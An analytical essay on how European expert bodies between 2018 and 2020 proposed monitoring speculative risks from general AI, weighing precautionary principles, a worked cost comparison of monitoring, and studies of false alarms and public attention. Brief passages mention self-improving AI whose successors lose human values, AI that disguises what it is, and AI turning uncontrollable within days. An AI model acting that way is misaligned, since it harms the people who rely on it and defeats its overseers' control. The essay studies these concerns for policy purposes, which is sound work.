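# Monitoring speculative AI risks: when precaution is justified and when human rights law should change

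## The European texts that asked for monitoring of general AI, and the terms they use

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Authors define it differently and disagree about when, or whether, anyone will build it. When European expert bodies discussed the subject between 2018 and 2020, they had no general AI to examine, and nobody could reliably estimate the probability of one appearing. They had only an argument that such a system could do great harm. A speculative risk is a possible harm that has an argument behind it but no observed case and no reliable probability.

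A government can monitor a speculative risk before deciding whether to regulate it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (Muller, 2020) recommended this for general AI. Catelijne Muller, a jurist at the Dutch foundation ALLAI, wrote it for the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was studying whether AI needed its own legal instrument. The committee's work led to a treaty in 2024. The Council of Europe, the Strasbourg organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the European Union.

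Nearly all of Muller's report concerns AI already in use, such as facial recognition, predictive policing, hiring software and the scoring of citizens. General AI comes up only in the last numbered paragraph, 79, where she wrote that one can hypothesise "certain critical long-term concerns" by looking further into the future. She wrote that some people count artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence among these concerns, while many others believe them to be unrealistic. She noted that none of them existed, but concluded that close monitoring is necessary to determine whether human rights, democracy and rule-of-law systems need ongoing adaptation.

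That "nevertheless" is important because Muller did not decide between the people who took general AI seriously and those who thought it unrealistic. She wanted monitoring whichever group was right. Any adequate justification for spending money to watch for something that many experts think will never come has to allow for the possibility that those experts are correct.

A separate question is whether events since 2020 have shown the concern to be warranted. The answer does not settle whether the precaution was sensible. A forest service that posts a fire lookout in a dry summer has acted sensibly even if nothing burns, and a fire does not prove that the lookout stood in the right place. The last question is what the monitors would have to find before a parliament, a court or the parties to a treaty ought to act, since Muller wanted the monitoring to inform a decision about changing the law.

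### Risk, uncertainty and black swans

Muller wrote that the long-term concerns call for "a risk-based approach in view of possible unknown unknowns and 'black swans'". The three technical terms in that phrase are not easy to reconcile.

The term "risk" causes difficulty. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used it only for cases in which people can measure the odds, either from how something is made, as with a die, or from many past cases. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. A fire insurer deals with risk because thousands of houses have burned before, while someone who opens an entirely new kind of business deals with uncertainty.

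Suppose a harm would cost €1 billion. If its probability in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is €1 million a year, and a government can compare that with the cost of prevention. If all anyone can say is that the probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss is between €100 million and €1,000 a year, and the comparison is nearly useless. General AI in 2020 was a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense, so nobody had the probability that a risk-based approach, taken literally, required.

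Muller's own scheme makes the choice of words even odder. Five paragraphs earlier, she had recommended a "precautionary and principle-based" approach for AI applications that pose unacceptable risks or threaten substantial harm or systemic failure, and had suggested a risk-based approach for the others. Under the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions, a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay action against a serious threat. Superintelligence, if it belongs in this scheme, would seem to fall under precaution. Perhaps Muller thought that a mere possibility did not count as a threat, but it is at least as likely that she took the phrase from an earlier EU text.

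An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has yet thought to list. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the expression famous at a press briefing in 2002. General AI does not qualify, since Muller listed it, even though people did not know whether it would come or what it would do. The distinction matters because a watcher can choose what to measure only for a danger that has been named. For unlisted dangers, a government can keep capable people on hand and hope that they notice something odd, but it cannot tell them where to look.

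"Black swan" is Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term. In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former trader used it for events that lie outside what people normally expect, have an extreme impact, and are explained afterwards as though anyone could have seen them coming. The EU experts whose wording Muller followed didn't cite Taleb and used the term more loosely, for a high-impact event so rare that nobody may ever have observed it. General AI might fit this looser sense, but it could hardly lie outside the expectations of a committee that had spent months arguing about it, as Taleb's sense requires. From here on, "black swan" is used in the looser sense.

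### Monitoring, triggers and restrictions

Muller asked for monitoring, a word that can easily be read as meaning more than she intended. In a town beneath a volcano, for example, geologists might count the small earthquakes under the mountain every day. Their count is an indicator, something people measure repeatedly to see whether a danger is getting nearer. The council might then require the mayor to meet the geologists and rule on an evacuation if the count reaches fifty a day. That threshold is a trigger, a value or event fixed in advance at which a named body must review or act.

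Restrictive measures are the bans, licences, limits and duties that an authority imposes because of a risk. The evacuation order is one, and a ban on building near the crater would be another. Lead time is the time between deciding on a response and having it in place. If the town needs two days to find buses and put the order into force, a trigger that leaves it one day is no use. A false alarm is a warning that leads to action against a danger that turns out not to exist, and someone bears the losses from that action.

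The geologists restrict nobody by counting. Muller likewise recommended precautionary monitoring, which means paying to watch a possible danger before there is proof of it, without yet restricting anyone. An objection to banning research on general AI is therefore not necessarily an objection to her proposal. An argument strong enough to justify paying the geologists may also be far too weak to justify evacuating the town. AI companies have since announced their own triggers, called capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model at which its developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

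### The draft of December 2018

The wording of paragraph 79 goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 experts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a section on "critical concerns", which covered the identification of people without their consent, AI systems that hide what they are, the scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and, at the end, "potential longer-term concerns". The members stated that they had not agreed on the section as a whole. They added a second notice above the last part, calling it "highly controversial" and asking the public to comment on it in particular.

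The group argued that all AI of the day was confined to particular domains and needed trained engineers to specify its targets exactly, but that looking further ahead raised speculative concerns. These scenarios might be very unlikely, but some could cause very great harm. The group therefore proposed to monitor them and to invest resources in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy" about them, which means funding research to learn more about them. It proposed no new restrictions at this point and no change in anybody's rights.

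The members named three examples and gave reasons for each in footnotes. Artificial consciousness meant AI systems that may have subjective experience. The members conceded that science had no widely accepted theory of consciousness, but if such systems were possible, developers might create large amounts of suffering in them, and some might have to be treated as having specific rights. According to the same footnote, laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they aimed to build artificial consciousness. An artificial moral agent would make its own moral judgements and act on them. The members worried that this would make it hard to hold a person responsible for the result.

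The third example was "unsupervised recursively self-improving" AGI, a general AI able to build a more powerful successor, which might build another in turn. The danger was that later systems might not keep human values, however carefully designers had put them into the first. The group said this concern did not apply to existing systems that improve by gathering experience, but it still wanted research in the area to follow safety conditions and an ethics of risk. This example is far narrower than general AI, because a system could do most human intellectual work without ever designing its successor, and the footnote's argument would not apply to such a system.

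Another footnote dealt with black swans. The members wrote that the probability of such an event is "not computable using scientific methods", since nobody may ever have observed one. But a lack of observations does not by itself make a probability impossible to compute. Engineers estimate the chance of accidents that no reactor of a given design has ever had by working out which parts would have to fail together and how often each fails. They can do this because they have a tested model of how the accident would happen, which people studying general AI lacked. The footnote also fits badly with the main text, where the group had just written that the probability of the scenarios "may from today's perspective be very low". If a probability cannot be computed, there is little ground for calling it low or high.

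### The quarrel inside the group

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the chief advocate of the long-term passage. Most of what outsiders know about the quarrel comes from him and his allies. In his slides for a meeting at the European Parliament in March 2019, he listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. He complained that industry dominated the guidelines, that they no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", and that artificial consciousness and AGI were still among the "unsolved issues".

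The fullest account is *No red lines*, an article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, published in English by AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. It describes two disputes. One concerned the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The expert group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define them. They listed autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated identification by face and AI that operates in disguise. Industry members then pressed to drop the term. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

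The long-term passage had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. The article is based on interviews with members and includes no reply from Dignum or Floridi, so it gives only one side. The only reason it gives for their objection is that the passage went too far. Although the people telling this version blamed industry for much else, they attributed the pressure against the long-term passage to scholars of AI ethics.

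The independent experts disagreed about the passage. Metzinger wanted it included, and Dignum and Floridi, on this account, wanted it removed. So the cuts don't show that companies buried a warning the independent experts shared. As far as anyone can tell from outside, the group was divided over whether a very unlikely danger belongs in an official document at all, which figures about AI progress would not have settled. The dispute does not seem to have been mainly about the odds, since Metzinger himself told the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely, though he denied that this was a reason to ignore them.

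Accounts of this dispute sometimes include a submission by Avin and Belfield, two researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who were outside the group and took no side. They answered the public consultation with advice on robustness, safety and the malicious use of AI, but did not discuss the long-term passage or AGI. CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* names the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of the group's 52 experts.

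### The final text of April 2019

The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The main text keeps a shortened passage on longer-term concerns, in which the members called for "regular assessments" of these topics. A footnote lists strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as examples, which some members accepted and many others thought unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta were therefore wrong to write that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely". They partly corrected this a few lines later, where they wrote that what was left was "hidden in a footnote".

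Metzinger's own verdicts vary in the same way. In an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts in English, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", but also called them the best in the world on the subject. In a more careful passage, which appears in the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom's (2019) blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, he wrote that the legal foundations were excellent and the choice of principles at least acceptable, but that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. Haggstrom had helped Metzinger draft text for the guidelines, without success, and shared his disappointment, so his account is not neutral.

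"Destroyed" is a strong word, but it is much more accurate than "ignore". In December, a reader could learn from the footnotes why someone might worry about a self-improving AGI, and look for the weak step in the reasoning. By April, the members had cut those reasons and the proposal to invest in research. They kept the labels, along with the statement that many members thought the labels unrealistic.

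The later version is better in two respects, though. First, the group wrote that the probability of a black swan can be estimated only with high uncertainty, where it had earlier written that nobody could compute it. The new claim is easier to defend, and governments can at least track a rough estimate to see whether it changes. They cannot tie a decision to a probability that nobody can compute, so any trigger would have to be an event or a measured ability. Second, the group asked for regular assessments, which are already a simple form of monitoring. Members could have satisfied the draft by funding a research project and reading its findings once.

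### What Muller added

Muller had been one of the 52 experts who worked on the guidelines, which would explain why her wording is so close to theirs. She kept the references to unknown unknowns and black swans, and the statement that some people take the examples seriously while many others do not. She also cited an analysis of EU policy that she had written in 2020 with Dignum, one of the two reported opponents of the long-term passage. By then, it seems, both camps could accept a sentence that recorded the disagreement.

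Muller moved AGI and the other examples from the footnote back into the body of the text. She also replaced "regular assessments" with "close monitoring", which she called necessary. Her most important change was to give the monitoring a purpose. The EU group had wanted to know more about long-term risks in general, whereas Muller wanted to find out whether human rights, democracy and rule-of-law systems had to adapt, so only her version connects monitoring to a possible change in the law.

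Near the start of her report, she defined narrow AI as systems that can perform only very specific tasks, but she did not define general AI, which she wanted monitored. Defining it as any AI that is not narrow would not work well, since a system that handles a hundred different tasks badly is not narrow, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. Two monitors with different definitions could look at the same system, and one could report in good faith that general AI had arrived while the other reported, also in good faith, that it was still far off.

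### Question zero and the five responses

Just before paragraph 79, Muller had set out what a society can do when existing law fails to protect people from AI, or fails to protect them in time. It should pause, she wrote, and settle what she called "question zero": whether to permit the particular system or use at all, and on what terms. She listed five possible responses:

- a moratorium, a ban (temporary or indefinite) or other restrictions on the system or use, which she called red lines;
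- new human rights as safeguards against new kinds of harm;
- changes to existing human rights, to allow for responsible development and use of AI;
- a specific mechanism of democratic oversight for the system or use;
- a duty on the private owners of powerful AI systems to align their development and governance with the interests of the people affected and of society at large.

The choice among them should depend on the system's context and purpose, and on the severity, scale and likelihood of its impact on individuals and society. Her candidates for red lines included indiscriminate facial recognition, mass surveillance, social scoring and covert AI. The rights she suggested considering included a right to human autonomy, agency and oversight over AI, a right to an explanation of AI outcomes, and a separate right to physical, psychological and moral integrity in the face of profiling and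 emotion recognition. All of these respond to technologies that people were already selling or using in 2020, or could at least describe in detail.

Muller did not write that the same procedure could deal with general AI, and in paragraph 79 she mentioned neither question zero nor the five responses. The procedure is an awkward fit because question zero is about a particular system or use, and no general AI system existed in 2020. A legislator who waits until one exists can ask the question properly, but a new right or oversight body may then take years to create. A legislator who asks earlier has to rule on something that nobody can yet describe, and may write a rule that does not cover the system when it arrives. The duty on owners of powerful systems seems to suit general AI best, because it applies to a company and its conduct and does not depend on a definition of general intelligence.

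The responses also differ considerably in how strong a monitor's evidence must be. To support a ban, the evidence must justify stopping people from doing something. A new oversight mechanism costs money and causes some inconvenience, so weaker evidence may be enough. Muller's "adaptations" could mean any response in this range, so a monitor working from paragraph 79 would not know how strong a finding had to be before it was worth reporting.

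### Who watches, and for what

None of the three texts named a monitor. The EU group asked for regular assessments without specifying who should carry them out or how often. It almost certainly did not mean itself, since it was an advisory body with two documents to deliver. For ordinary AI, it wrote a checklist for developers and deployers, tested it with volunteers from June to December 2019 through a survey and interviews, and issued a revised version in July 2020, as the European Commission reports. But a company that completes the checklist for its own product does not learn how near general AI is. For AI systems in use, Muller proposed a public registry and compulsory assessments of their effect on human rights. Either might have supplied a monitor with information, but she did not connect them with paragraph 79.

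No one chose indicators either. The closest thing to a list came from Avin and Belfield at Cambridge. They pointed out that governments already monitor fissile materials and chemical plants, and suggested that under certain circumstances it might be feasible to monitor the inputs to AI (hardware, talent, code and data) in a similar way. They also wanted more rigorous tracking of AI progress. They were concerned about criminals, terrorists and hostile states, not general AI, but someone watching for general AI could have started with much the same measurements. The group did not take up the idea in its passage on long-term concerns.

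The three texts also set no trigger, that is, no measured value at which an official had to act. No one had worked out the lead time, meaning how early a warning would have to come for a change in European human rights law to be ready when people needed it. All three texts were advice. The EU guidelines were not binding, and Muller's report carried a note that her opinions were not necessarily those of the committee or of the Council of Europe. Even a few years later, no office existed to receive a finding that general AI was close, and no one had a duty to answer one.

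## Why watch for a danger that may not exist

The main reason the European texts gave for monitoring general AI was that it might do very great harm, even if this was unlikely. That reason is too weak on its own, because it applies equally to an alien invasion. Governments have limited staff and money, and cannot investigate every catastrophe people can imagine. Anyone arguing for monitoring therefore has to explain why this danger warrants it when most imaginable dangers do not, and why a government may start monitoring on evidence far too weak to justify a ban.

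### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations Earth Summit in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. This is a weak version because governments may still delay for other reasons, such as expense. It also does not specify how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, which courts have since had to work out. Because the measures must be cost-effective, cheap ones are the easiest to defend, and monitoring is usually cheap.

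Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, quote the Rio wording but defend a much stronger principle. Under theirs, anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm must first show with near-certainty that it is safe. They reserve this for ruin, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as the extinction of humanity. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will almost certainly survive, but the chance of surviving 10,000 such risks is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 50,000 is under 1%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also count ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh, however small the probability of ruin.

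The first argument assumes that the risk stays roughly the same each time. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000, so the argument supports making a technology steadily safer as well as refusing it. The second argument also applies to a ban on AI, which might leave some tiny chance of extinction, perhaps from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. The expected loss from the ban would then be infinite too, and comparing expected losses would no longer show which option is better. Taleb and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the principle only where harm could spread through an entire system. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread, but would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. People disagree about whether general AI poses a "genuine" risk in their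 sense.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when it is reasonable to plan for the worst. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He took three conditions for its use from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added a fourth, that the bad outcomes must be realistic. General AI met the first condition in 2020. It is doubtful that a ban would meet the second, because people who hope AI will cure diseases care a great deal about what they would lose. The EU's experts disagreed about whether the bad outcomes were realistic.

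Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) is more useful for someone who only wants to watch for a danger. Steel, also a philosopher, argues that a precaution should be proportional. By this he means first that it must be consistent, so the reasoning that justifies it does not also count against it, and second that a government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Stopping all AI research merely because someone can hypothesize that it would cause a catastrophe fails the consistency test, since someone can also hypothesize that stopping it would cause one. It is much harder to think of a catastrophe that would follow from paying a few people to read papers and run tests.

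### A worked comparison of costs

Suppose a danger will cost 1,000 if it is real and nobody acts. Preventive action costs 50 and always works. Monitoring costs 1. If the danger is real, the monitor detects it in time in 70% of cases, and the government pays the 50 and avoids the loss. If the danger is not real, the monitor raises a false alarm in 10% of cases, and the government pays the 50 for nothing.

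Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 1,000p, and acting at once costs 50 whatever p is. The expected cost of monitoring is

1 + p(0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 1,000) + (1 − p)(0.1 × 50) = 6 + 330p.

| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Act now | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 7.65 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 9.30 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 22.50 |
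| 10% | 100 | 50 | 39 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 72 |

Monitoring costs least when the probability of the danger is between about 0.9% and about 13.3%. Below that range, doing nothing costs less, and above it, acting now does. Justifying preventive action therefore takes a probability about fifteen times as high as justifying monitoring. If monitoring isn't an option, the government should ignore the danger below 5% and act above it, so an official who can say only that the probability is "a few per cent" can't tell which to do. If monitoring is an option, the same official can be fairly confident that it is the right choice.

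When p is close to zero, monitoring costs 6 in total, and 5 of that is the expected cost of responding to false alarms. At a probability of 1%, about 14 in every 15 alarms would be false. Acting on an alarm would still make sense, because the alarm raises the probability to about 6.6%, just above the 5% at which action is worth the cost. But a minister who expected most alarms to be right would soon stop listening to them. It would be cheaper to respond to a first alarm with a closer investigation and spend the 50 only if that confirmed the danger.

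The assumption that monitoring gives a timely warning of 70% of real dangers matters even more. If it gives a timely warning of only 20%, because the signs appear late or the response takes a long time to arrange, monitoring costs 6 + 805p and is the best choice only when p is between about 3.1% and 5.5%. If the figure falls below about 12%, monitoring is never the best choice, and the government has to decide between ignoring the danger and acting at once. The case for monitoring depends on the danger approaching slowly enough for people to respond, so someone who believes that AI could go from harmless to uncontrollable within a few days should not want it as the main policy.

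A government that monitors a risk can still impose restrictions later, when it knows more. The usual objection is that by then it will be too late, which is one half of a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Kolt (2024) quotes him in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article on large-scale harms from AI: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology has become part of the economy and is expensive to control. Monitoring can reveal the need sooner, though it does not remove the dilemma. The example ignores the rising cost of control. If waiting doubled the cost of action to 100, monitoring would be cheapest between about 1.7% and 10.8%, a narrower but still wide range.

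The example also has problems that different numbers would not fix. It assumes that someone knows the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, but people normally learn these from past cases, and a speculative risk has none. It assumes that preventive action works, but in 2020 nobody knew of any action that would reliably have made general AI safe. It measures every loss on the same scale, no matter who bears it. It also assumes that the government responds to the alarm, but nobody had a duty to respond to the monitoring that Muller recommended.

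Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, does not support monitoring. At worst, a government that monitors pays for the monitor, misses the danger and loses 1,001, which is worse than the worst result of doing nothing. Someone who reasons only from worst cases will always prefer to act now. To justify monitoring, people have to consider likelihoods, however roughly.

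### Pascal's mugging

The example sets no limit on the size of the loss, and a large enough loss would justify any measure at any probability above zero. If the loss is raised from 1,000 to 100,000, monitoring becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and acting at once becomes better than monitoring at about 1 in 700.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is rational to bet on God because the prize is infinite. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until the promised amount, multiplied by the tiny probability that he will deliver it, exceeds what is in the wallet. Almost everyone agrees that Pascal should keep the wallet,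 but they disagree about which step in the calculation is wrong.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), who co-founded CSER in Cambridge, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle might seem open to the Pascal's mugging objection. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that anyone applying the principle has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that machine-learning researchers in one often-cited survey gave a median probability of 5% to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence.

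This reply depends on the survey. If the researchers had no sound basis for their answers, 5% is no more credible than the mugger's promise, even though it is larger. The cost comparison provides a better reply, at least for monitoring. Pascal has no way to check the mugger's promise before handing over his money. Similarly, if a danger has no signs to look for, the chance of detecting it in time is 0%, and monitoring costs more than doing nothing at every probability, however large the loss. So a government can ask anyone who proposes a danger to name something observable that would make it more or less likely, and decline to monitor it if they cannot. Avin and Belfield's list of inputs to AI would have passed that test in 2019, while an invasion from space mostly fails it. The test doesn't stop anyone from using the same multiplication to demand an immediate ban, which is another reason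 to keep the two proposals separate.

### Precaution has risks of its own

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the most influential objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every course of action, including the cautious one. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is certainly safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If the principle forbids risking people's lives, it forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they notice some risks and neglect others.

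Kolt repeats the objection for AI, where heavy restrictions could hold back the tools that would make the technology safer. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that breakthroughs from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established companies and suppresses experiments. These are good reasons to be slow to restrict AI. They count much less against monitoring it, unless monitoring makes legislation more likely regardless of the findings. A government can reduce that danger by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which reviews.

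According to Kolt, Sunstein thinks maximin, or worst-case reasoning, is generally a poor guide to public policy but a useful one when we cannot assign probabilities to catastrophic outcomes. Knight called this situation uncertainty.

Sunstein's objection is also less damaging when a regulator can do more than allow or ban something. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes such a case. In the 1970s, American scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, so a ban would have replaced one danger with another. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. It then monitored the plants and helped those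 that failed. Within a year of the monitoring starting, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

Monitors can still do harm by publishing a warning too early. In 1998, a small study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Health authorities never restricted the vaccine and kept recommending it, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell for a time because the study had alarmed parents. Large studies later found no link. A body that watches for general AI would also have to consider who reads its provisional findings.

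### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Critics of precaution had long argued that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. For a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm of this kind. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, and counted it as a false alarm only if an authority had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

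| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Someone raised an alarm, but no authority regulated | 11 |
| The critics looked at only one of the hazards | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms, all American, were a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize because officials expected another major outbreak of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not prevent warranted precautions.

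The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to recognise a false alarm at the time. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the virus behind the deadly pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the health authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and six of the patients had died. The government suspended the programme.

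One member of the official advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would work only if a later warning left enough time to vaccinate people. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because they thought too many people would fall ill before the vaccine reached them. With hindsight, storing the vaccine would have been the better choice, but their objection was serious, and Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong at the time.

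Four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't measure how often precaution fails, because the 88 are only the cases that critics had complained about, and most came from a handful of books and articles. Nobody counted all the precautionary measures that governments took in the same period, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Requiring high confidence that no harm exists before calling a case a false alarm also keeps the count low. If half of the 32 disputed cases eventually proved harmless, there would be 20 false alarms. Of the cases with a clear verdict, 28 were real risks and 4, or one in eight, were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might have sorted the cases differently. Their publisher, the European Environment Agency, was not neutral, since its *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the same report, blames opposition to the principle partly on vested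 interests.

The review has two further limits as evidence about general AI. First, it covers health and the environment, and the four false alarms all began with something people had observed: sick soldiers, rats with bladder tumours, animals that did badly on irradiated food, and a crop disease that had already destroyed harvests. None was speculative in the sense that general AI was in 2020, and false alarms are likely to be more common where there is less evidence. Second, Hansen and Tickner do not count a decision to study a risk further as regulation, so monitoring alone could never have produced a false alarm in their count. This fits the argument that watching restricts nobody, but the review therefore cannot show how often watching is a waste of money.

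### Invented probabilities

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, argue that expected-cost reasoning works best with frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips, while the probabilities people give for general AI are personal judgements about something without precedent. Multiplying such a judgement by the value of countless future generations makes a guess look like a measurement, and the product will outweigh any harm to people alive today. They add that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. They think it comparably plausible that human rights violations could erode democracy until societies could no longer cooperate against a serious threat, but this path to collapse receives far less attention.

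Price answers the complaint about missing data by arguing that risk managers always work with rough and disputed judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, there had been too few launches to settle how dangerous it was. NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Those estimates were poor, but the people responsible would have had to decide whether to launch even if they had refused to estimate the risk.

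That is true, but the engineers had designed and tested the part that failed, whereas nobody had tested a general AI. It is safer not to rely on a precise probability. The cost comparison only requires the official to judge whether the probability lies between roughly 1% and 13%. Someone who believes it could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000,000 cannot make even that judgement, since most of that range lies below the point at which monitoring is worthwhile. Such a person can still compare the two possible mistakes. Watching wastes 6 on average if the danger is not real, and reduces the expected loss from 1,000 to 336 if it is. This shows what the sceptics lose if they are right and the government watches anyway, but it does not prove that the government should watch.

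Loi and colleagues also argue that cost-benefit analysis cannot account for dignity or autonomy, which should not be sacrificed for a benefit elsewhere, however large. This is a strong objection to restricting people's rights because of a calculation. It is a weaker objection to monitoring, as long as the monitors measure what AI systems can do and do not spy on the people who build or use them. Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously, are open to forecasting methods, and reject general AI only as the sole focus of policy. An assessment of the kind Muller wanted, in one paragraph of a long report about present-day systems, seems compatible with their position.

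### Attention to present harms

Many critics of long-term warnings think talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large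 their impact would be. In the third experiment, participants rated all three.

The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

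One result did suggest that existential threats distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. There may be a small distraction effect on this one measure, but the evidence is weak. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title and closer to the findings.

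Similarly, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, reports that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It also reports that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Warnings that hold so little public attention are unlikely to crowd out everything else.

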